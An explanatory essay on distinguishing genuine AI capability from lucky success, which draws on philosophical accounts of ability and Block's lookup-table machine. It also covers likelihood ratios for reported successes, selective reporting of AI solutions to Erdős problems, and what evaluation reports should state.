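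Adding checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models that acted as judges of maths answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change cut wrong acceptances by a quarter. Likewise, if a test suite and a formal specification come from the same misunderstanding of the task, a wrong program can satisfy both.

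## Lucky success and ability

A random typist that happened to type a correct program would have done the task, but few people would conclude that the typist can program. Philosophers studied this difference between doing something and being able to do it long before language models existed, mostly with examples from sport and games.

### The darts player and the pack of cards

In 1975, the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't do it again. The throw shows that hitting the bull was possible for this player, but Kenny denies that it shows an ability to do so.

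Kenny was arguing against a natural account of ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the modal analysis. On this account, people are able to do something if they do it in some possible situation that meets a condition. The condition specifies which facts to hold fixed. Jane can ride her bicycle if we hold fixed only the facts about her body, but not if we also hold fixed that someone has stolen the bicycle. Since the actual situation normally meets the condition, anyone who has done something was able to do it, including the darts player.

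On this account, a uniform random typist would be able to write every program, because for any program there is a possible run in which the typist produces it. The monkey argument depends on rejecting this result. Its premise, which Kenny also accepts, is that it is possible to succeed at a task without having the ability to do it, and its conclusion is that a language model's successes may be of this kind.

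In Kenny's second example, someone with a pack of cards can pick a card that is either red or black on request, because any card will do, but can't pick a red card on request, or a black one. Ability differs from possibility here, because if it is possible to pick a card that is red or black, then it is possible to pick a red one or possible to pick a black one. Similarly, a random typist can produce some three-character text on request but not `a+b`.

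Defenders of the modal analysis can answer the darts example by adopting a weaker logic, in which doing something doesn't imply being able to do it. This doesn't help with the card example, because the rule about "or" holds even in the weakest standard logic of possibility. Some philosophers therefore say that ability requires success across a set of nearby situations. The darts player doesn't meet this requirement, because a slightly different grip or angle would have sent the dart elsewhere.

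### How reliable is reliable enough?

Another traditional account says that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. But a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses still has the ability to make such putts. The philosopher Romy Jaster's "success view" allows for occasional failures. In simplified form, it says that people have the ability to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to.

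The success rate required for ability depends on the activity. A good baseball batter gets a hit in about three of ten attempts, but a surgeon with that success rate at a routine operation would not be competent. In machine learning, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly sets a minimum success probability for each task to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. Codex solved the three HumanEval problems described earlier with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. It counts as able to solve only the first if the threshold is 0.5, and the first two if the threshold is 0.1.

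The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes several distinctions that help with such cases:

- A trained tennis player without a racket has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve now. A language model that can't open a project's files is in a similar position when it comes to fixing the project's bugs.
- Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a simple sense. An intentional ability also requires some control over the result, although philosophers disagree about how much, and at least one doubts that "able" has this second sense.
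- A player who can serve only on a well-kept court without wind has a more local ability than one who can serve almost anywhere.

The random typist that produces a working program had only the simple ability to do so.

Reliability on one task isn't enough for ability, because a generator that always outputs `a+b` completes the addition function every time. One can exclude this generator by requiring reliability on other tasks too, such as subtraction, or by asking why it succeeded.

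### Success because of skill

The philosopher Ernest Sosa takes the second approach. In Sosa's example, an archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, skilful (Sosa says "adroit") if it comes from the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and skilful but not apt.

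The typist's `a+b` is accurate but shows no skill. When a strong model writes a program that fails only on an empty list, the program shows skill but isn't accurate. If a model chooses the right method for a maths problem and then makes two sign errors that cancel out, its answer is like the arrow in the wind, in that it shows skill but is accurate only by luck.

An apt success can be rare, so we can't judge whether a success was apt from the success rate alone. An archer may hit a very distant target only once in twenty shots and still owe every hit to skill, because a beginner would almost never hit it. Similarly, a language model that solves a hard programming problem once in 1,000 attempts may owe that success to what it learned in training, because a uniform typist would almost never solve it. On AIME problems, though, the same success rate is no better than random guessing.

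### Does the ability belong to the generator or to the whole system?

Suppose a generator writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, and a reliable test picks it out. With up to 5,000 attempts, this combination returns a correct program 99.3% of the time. By Jaster's standard, the combination has the ability, while the generator alone, with one attempt, does not.

There is a good case for crediting the combination of generator and test with ability. Human programmers also write drafts, run them and throw many away, and nobody says a programmer can't write a sorting routine because the first draft crashed. Usually only the version the programmer hands over matters, so private failures just use up time and money. Darts is different because every throw counts, so a player who threw 5,000 darts in private and showed only the one that hit the bull would still be bad at darts.

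The case for judging the generator alone is that the test, which often comes from someone else, identifies the correct outputs. Without an oracle to do this, the Llama model that reached 98% coverage on MATH was right only about 41% of the time. Likewise, someone who opens a three-digit lock by trying all 1,000 codes has the ability to open it but did not know the code. Human programmers also differ from a generator that makes independent attempts, because they learn from each failure and often write the tests themselves.

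Both answers are defensible because they concern different abilities. Some philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. The generator's success rate on a single attempt reflects a narrow ability, and an external test adds to its wide abilities. A company that has good tests and wants working code should care about how the generator and tests perform together. If it wants to use the same model where no test exists, the narrow ability matters more. The distinction is less natural for an agent that writes its own tests and uses the results to revise its code, because testing is then part of what the agent does.

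A claim about what a generator and a test can do together must also state the number of attempts allowed, because with unlimited attempts even a random typist with a test would succeed. With a million attempts, the random typist with a test completes the addition function about 90% of the time, so we can fairly say that it can do that task, but not tasks that need much longer programs.

### Block's stored conversations

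The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), asked whether even perfectly reliable behaviour shows intelligence. In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block argued against a refined version of the test, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything the judge might type.

Block imagines a machine that has this capacity and works as follows:

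1. A very large team lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite, because there are only so many things one can type in an hour.
2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

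According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and its conversation reflects only the intelligence of its programmers. Block compares it to Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves on to the other. Block would still call the machine unintelligent even if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because all it does is look things up.

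Block accepts that the machine has the capacity to converse, and denies only that this makes it intelligent. The example therefore shows that two systems with the same abilities may produce their answers differently, and that this difference can matter to whether we call them intelligent. It doesn't show that reliable success can occur without an ability.

The stored table's replies depend on everything the judge has typed, and each is right the first time because the team finished the work before the test began. The random typist's output doesn't depend on the question, and all its work happens during the test, with an oracle to reject its failures. The table requires enormous storage, while the typist requires enormous amounts of time. But blind search could also produce the table if an enumerator listed every possible hour of typing and the team acted as the oracle, keeping only the sensible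 conversations.

### Do physical limits restore the inference?

An obvious reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, giving 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends behavioural tests against Block's argument in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). He also wrote a paper on the subject titled "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

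A smaller version of the machine stores one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of conversations depends only on the judge's 50 sentences. That number is still 10^750. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table that stored one conversation per atom could cover five exchanges but not six.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence means. He also suggests that a version people could build might do well enough. It could use a restricted vocabulary, such as the 850 words of Basic English, or combine a smaller table with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning people's statements into questions. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since people in a long test also get bored and misread things.

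Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. One could therefore say that sensible behaviour shows intelligence only if the system produces it without such an explosion. Block answers that this adds a condition about what happens inside the system, and so gives up the claim that behaviour is enough to show intelligence. The condition is also hard to state, because a clever version of the table might meet it if the explosion only has to be postponed until after the test, while a requirement to avoid the explosion completely might exclude human beings.

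Block's argument seems right as an argument about meaning, but for real machines, physical limits restore much of the inference. If a system of known size handles far more different inputs than it could store answers for, it must be doing something other than looking up complete answers. This inference depends on the system's size as well as its behaviour, and it works only if the test draws on a very large range of inputs. The answers to HumanEval's 164 problems would fit in a small text file, so no physical limit prevents a model from having memorised them.

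### A definition for machine-learning models

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this literature to language models. One of their examples, a model called UNIFORM, picks tokens at random, as the random typist picks keys. It could produce any answer a language model gives, but Harding and Sharadin think very few claims about what it can do are true.

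They believe that researchers usually count a model as able to do a task if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. This definition excludes UNIFORM but not success by coincidence. In their example, Kevin seems to detect forged Ming vases but is really picking out the vases in the worst condition. If those happen to be the forgeries, he will score well without being able to detect forgeries.

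Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without assuming that the model has intentions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a short version of the definition.

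They also propose a test for trying. The output should change when a relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant parts do. Suppose a model answers 57 to 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model following an instruction to answer 57 to everything fails the first part, as does a list of common answers that is the same for every problem. UNIFORM fails the second part because its output varies even when the input stays the same.

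One objection is that a condition about trying can't exclude a generator that never tries. UNIFORM never tries, so it never fails when it tries, and on a literal reading it can do everything. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, a model that training has completely stopped from trying to produce hate speech. They suggest that one could also require a suitable action to be practically available to the model, measured by how likely the model is to produce it. This would exclude UNIFORM, but it makes the definition depend on a probability threshold again, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is still a borderline case.

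The test is also hard to apply to programs. A language model may write a different correct program each time it receives the same prompt, and under a strict reading of the test, this would count as not trying. Comparing the programs' behavior instead of their text would largely solve this.

Block's machine passes the test if its table is complete, because its replies change with the meaning of the questions. Harding and Sharadin accept that a behavioural test can't distinguish between two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and say that researchers may need to look inside the model. They also think it's fair to say that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries. This agrees with Block's view that the table machine has a capacity but no intelligence.

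Harding and Sharadin's account doesn't settle whether a test oracle counts as part of the system. They identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the sampling method as a background condition. But they regard this choice as largely conventional, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across evaluations can count as part of the model. They would treat especially complex additions as creating a new model. They also consider a perfect filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs. The model keeps its general ability to produce them, but the model and filter together can't. Adding an oracle has the opposite effect, since the generator and oracle together can do reliably what the generator alone does only rarely.

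### When failures count against an ability

A model that fails 999 times in 1,000 may still be more capable than its score suggests. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The best explanation may be that the student cheated or memorised the answers. But they argue that an isolated failure rarely shows that an ability is missing, because something else may have interfered with it. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters.

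The same caution applies to code. Yang's shorter token limit cut off most of the trained models' responses to programming problems, so those failures are weak evidence of whether the models could have solved the problems with more tokens. Researchers must be able to check this explanation, for instance by raising the limit, because otherwise they could explain away any failure.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that we can yet say language models have capabilities such as reasoning as inner attributes. Freiesleben proposes defining a capability by how it relates to a range of tasks and to other capabilities. In people, for example, reasoning involves tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving logic puzzles, and tends to go with good working memory. The pattern may differ in language models.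 On this view, a high score on one set of programming problems is not enough to show a general ability to program. A model with that ability should also do well at related tasks, such as finding bugs in other people's code or predicting a program's output.

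## What a reported success is evidence for

Most people learn what a model can do from announcements. A company or researcher reports that the model wrote a program or proof that passed a demanding test. How much this reveals about the model depends on how likely a different generator would have been to get the same result. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose we hear only that at least one of n independent attempts passed. For two generators with single-attempt success rates of p₁ and p₀, the ratio is

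[1 − (1 − p₁)^n] / [1 − (1 − p₀)^n]

Someone who thought the two generators equally likely beforehand should now favour the first by this ratio.

The table compares a strong model that passes 30% of the time, a weak model that passes once in 1,000 attempts, and a uniform typist whose chance of passing is 10^−30. The typist has roughly that chance when the shortest passing core has 15 characters.

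| Attempts | Strong model against weak model | Strong model against typist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 to 1 | 3 × 10^29 to 1 |
| 10 | 98 to 1 | 10^29 to 1 |
| 100 | 11 to 1 | 10^28 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 to 1 | 10^27 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.00005 to 1 | 10^26 to 1 |

A success on the only attempt is strong evidence for the strong model. At least one success in 10,000 attempts is almost no evidence for the strong model over the weak one, because the weak model would very probably have succeeded too, but it still rules out the typist. The monkey argument is therefore right that a success is less informative after many attempts, but wrong that random typing could explain it.

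This depends on the task. On a problem with a thousand possible answers, a random guesser also has a success rate of 0.001, so the middle column applies to the guesser. Because p₀ is the chance of passing the test, a test that accepts wrong answers raises p₀.

The failures are evidence as well. If we know that the first success came on attempt k, the ratio becomes

(p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(k−1)

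With the same two models, a first success on the tenth attempt favours the strong one by about 12 to 1. From the 18th attempt onwards it favours the weak one, because a model that passes 30% of the time would rarely fail 17 times in a row. If an announcement leaves out the failures, readers can't tell how many attempts the success took, and the missing number can reverse the conclusion about which model is the more likely source.

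### Successes with the failures left out

Researchers can also select among tasks. If a lab tries a model on hundreds of problems and announces the ones it solves, the same formula applies, with n as the number of problems. The best-documented case is the work on the Erdős problems, hundreds of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks them on a website.

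In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to report it, and that the failures they do report rarely spread. He recommended a public register that included failures. He estimated the true success rate for the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that rate still meant a considerable number of solutions, mostly to the easiest problems.

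If two tools each try 600 problems, one with a 1% success rate has a 99.8% chance of solving at least one, and one with a 10% success rate is practically certain to. You therefore can't tell the two tools apart from one announced solution, even though the first would solve about six problems and the second about 60.

One weakness of the register is that "solved" means only that a model produced what it presented as a solution, whether or not anyone has checked it, according to the host website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*. The number that survive checking can be much smaller. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, describes a screening of 700 problems marked as open, of which human experts judged that 13 had been addressed. For eight of the 13, the AI had found an existing solution in the literature, and the other five solutions were apparently new. Early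 reports of AI progress included many such literature finds. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature searches.

A formal proof removes most of the doubt about correctness, but people can still disagree about which problem it solves. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an agent on 353 Erdős statements written in Lean, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements came from seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

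The survey cautions against treating such records as repeated trials, because the problems and the standards of checking differ. Five in 700 and nine in 353 therefore do not measure the same success rate.

### A fixed list of problems

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

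A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. A reader who saw only the two proofs would correctly conclude that GPT-6 Astra could do research mathematics, but would not know that it failed on the other 66.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets and different settings, and kept these separate from the benchmark score. In total, the model resolved five conjectures. It made between two and five complete attempts at each of another 56 conjectures, 172 attempts in all, and resolved none of them. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per resolved conjecture. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or roughly $44,000 per resolved conjecture.

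Reported successes don't show how often a model succeeds unless the number of attempts is also reported. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that each result had reportedly cost less than $2,000, but that there was "no news" on how many problems OpenAI had spent as much on without reaching a solution. Ten solutions would be a 50% success rate if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, but only 0.5% if it had tried 2,000. In the second case, the cost per solution, counting failed attempts, could have been as high as $400,000.

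In its next release, in October, OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried. It published 722 papers on 372 open problems and said it had given the model about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are complete solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems tried. Another 27% settle special cases. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to judge how much guidance the model had on the rest.

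A 6% success rate on problems that had defeated mathematicians is very different from 6% on school exercises. None of these low rates is a sign of weak ability, and the solved problems aren't typical.

By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Selection among problems can explain very little of this success, because only a handful of open problems are as famous, so nobody could have tried thousands of them and announced the one that worked. The number of attempts at the same problem would still matter for comparing the models or estimating the cost of the next such proof.

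### Hard to find and easy to check

For some results, not knowing the number of attempts hardly affects the comparison with a monkey. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

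The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes three numbers and returns three. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking this takes a short calculation. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date their computer-checked version to the day of the announcement.

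Finding the map is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao points out that the map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all of them except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao's post gives 1,299). The map consists of three polynomials of degree at most seven, each with 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

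When multiplied out, the counterexample has 16 terms, with integer coefficients between −12 and 12. By a rough count, about 3 × 10^49 maps of degree up to seven fit this description. A blind enumerator restricted to these maps, testing a billion a second since the Big Bang, could have tested about 4 × 10^26 of them. Unless the maps include more than 10^22 other counterexamples, it would probably have found none. So whether Fable failed ten times or ten thousand times before succeeding makes no difference to the monkey argument.

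But the count makes the success look too impressive if the comparison is with a mathematician who has the right idea. Tao explains the map in terms of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. A search that starts from this observation is far shorter than one through arbitrary coefficients. Tao worked out the explanation after the map was known, and it doesn't establish how the model found the map.

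The unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI disproved with an internal model in May 2026, is a less clear-cut case. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof is a long argument, so checking it took far more work than a short calculation would. OpenAI, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, said it had tested a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems", and that this was the one for which the model produced a proof.

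The mathematician Brett Wick discusses the case in *The Infinite Monkeys Aren’t Random Anymore*, an essay on a Washington University in St. Louis website. Wick accepts part of the comparison with monkeys, because the system generates many ideas and discards most of them. But a model trained on mathematics concentrates on continuations that look like real arguments. Wick calls this difference from random typing "the whole story".

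Wick also doubts that the proof was the model's only attempt. OpenAI passed outputs through an automatic grader and studied how the success rate changed with more computing power. Neither makes much sense for a single answer, so Wick infers that the model made many attempts and that the published proof is the one that passed. The inference is reasonable, though it rests on the set-up and not on a count of attempts. If Wick is right, the model's single-attempt success rate is unknown, and the grader was essential, because without it a person would have had to read every failed proof to find the good one.

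The essay also suggests a limit on what the success shows about other problems. The disproof extends a construction Erdős had used and introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Wick suspects that some problems can be solved by recombining existing ideas in this way and that others need an idea nobody has had yet. If so, a model's success rate on the first kind would be a poor guide to its success rate on the second.

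### Optimisation power

The comparison with a typist can also serve as a scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It takes three steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Find the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome achieved.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm of one over that share.

For a pass/fail test and a uniform typist, this optimisation power equals the bits of improbability. Yudkowsky treats an outcome that would be very improbable without optimisation as strong evidence that something was optimising.

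Two comments under the essay identify real problems. One is that the measure ignores the number of trials. A natural correction is to subtract the bits that repeated attempts supply. The typist's success in the table above has a probability of 10^−30, or 99.7 bits. Ten thousand attempts supply 13.3 of these, leaving 86.4 bits, and 2^86.4 is about 10^26, the figure in the table's last row.

The other reader points out that improbability under one hypothesis isn't enough, because a likelihood ratio also depends on the probability under the alternative. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of only 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The first formula in this discussion avoids this problem because it includes both generators.

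The measure also depends on what it is compared against. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several proposals, assumes a default probability distribution over outcomes, which represents what would happen without the agent's action. A program that is 100 bits improbable for the typist is only 10 bits improbable for the weak model in the table, so a statement that a model exerted 100 bits is incomplete unless it specifies the default distribution.

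Similarly, Yudkowsky observes that people judging machines tend to ignore any solution they find obvious and are impressed only by what goes beyond it, even when a random process would almost never produce the obvious solution either. This may be part of the monkey argument's appeal. A working ten-line program looks unimpressive to a programmer, who compares it with other programmers' work, but selecting it from all the possible outputs of random typing takes hundreds of bits of information.

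### What a report should state

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao complains that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power and how much of the solution was already in the literature. The calculations above suggest a similar list for any verifiable task:

- the number of tasks tried and the attempts made at each, with the failures included
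- the total cost, and not just the cost of the attempt that worked
- what the generator could learn from the oracle before its final answer
- the rule that selected the reported answers, and whether the researchers chose it in advance
- the score of a guesser or a do-nothing agent under the same rules
- how often the generator succeeds when it repeats the same task

It is easy to overlook how a reported success was selected. Tao describes First Proof, a test on research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. In its second round, seven of ten problems had a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems. That score takes the best of the four systems on each problem, so it doesn't show that any one system solved seven.

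Results from repeated attempts are often the easiest useful addition to a report of success, because they help distinguish ability from luck. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of Adamczewski and Bloom's conjectures in six out of six attempts. Suppose we want to know whether its success rate on that conjecture is 90% or 30%. "At least one success in six attempts" favours the higher rate by only 1.1 to 1, while "six out of six" favours it by 729 to 1. The six disproofs also appear to contain three distinct arguments, which makes it less likely that the model was repeating one memorised proof.

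A few repeats still leave the success rate very uncertain. The model proved a second conjecture in four out of four attempts, but a generator with a success rate of only 50% would do that one time in 16.

Reliability can also be a score in itself. If c of N attempts pass, the unbiased estimate of the chance that k new attempts would all pass is

C(c, k) / C(N, k)

which mirrors the formula for pass@k. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provides suitable figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. From this result, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 71%, and the chance of three successes in three is 0.8%. An attacker who can try again unnoticed should be judged by the first number. A company that wants to rely on the model for routine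 work should look at the second.

Cost-controlled evaluation instead measures what a generator achieves for a given amount of money. But prices change, and a score near a spending limit changes with them. Adamczewski and Bloom first calculated GPT-6 Astra's spending using another model's prices, which were about half the real ones. The corrected figures put one disproof at $405, over the $300 limit. The score therefore fell from three conjectures to two, although the model's mathematical ability was the same.

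None of the three measures can replace the others. An agent that does nothing can be perfectly reliable on tasks that require no action, and a cheap guesser can do well on cost by getting lucky. A result can also be hundreds of bits beyond what a random typist could produce, even though the model produces it only once in a thousand attempts. Publishing the raw counts and costs lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

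The AI Security Institute publishes much of this for its simulated attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, so every earlier model would score zero if the institute counted only successes. The institute therefore also reports how many steps the models completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview finished the attack in only three of ten attempts, so each success cost more than three times as much as an average run.

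The institute plots these averages against the number of tokens the models used, shows the range between the best and worst runs, and gives the number of runs behind each average. For some models, it made 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. Any change in those models' results beyond 10 million tokens may therefore be partly due to the smaller sample.
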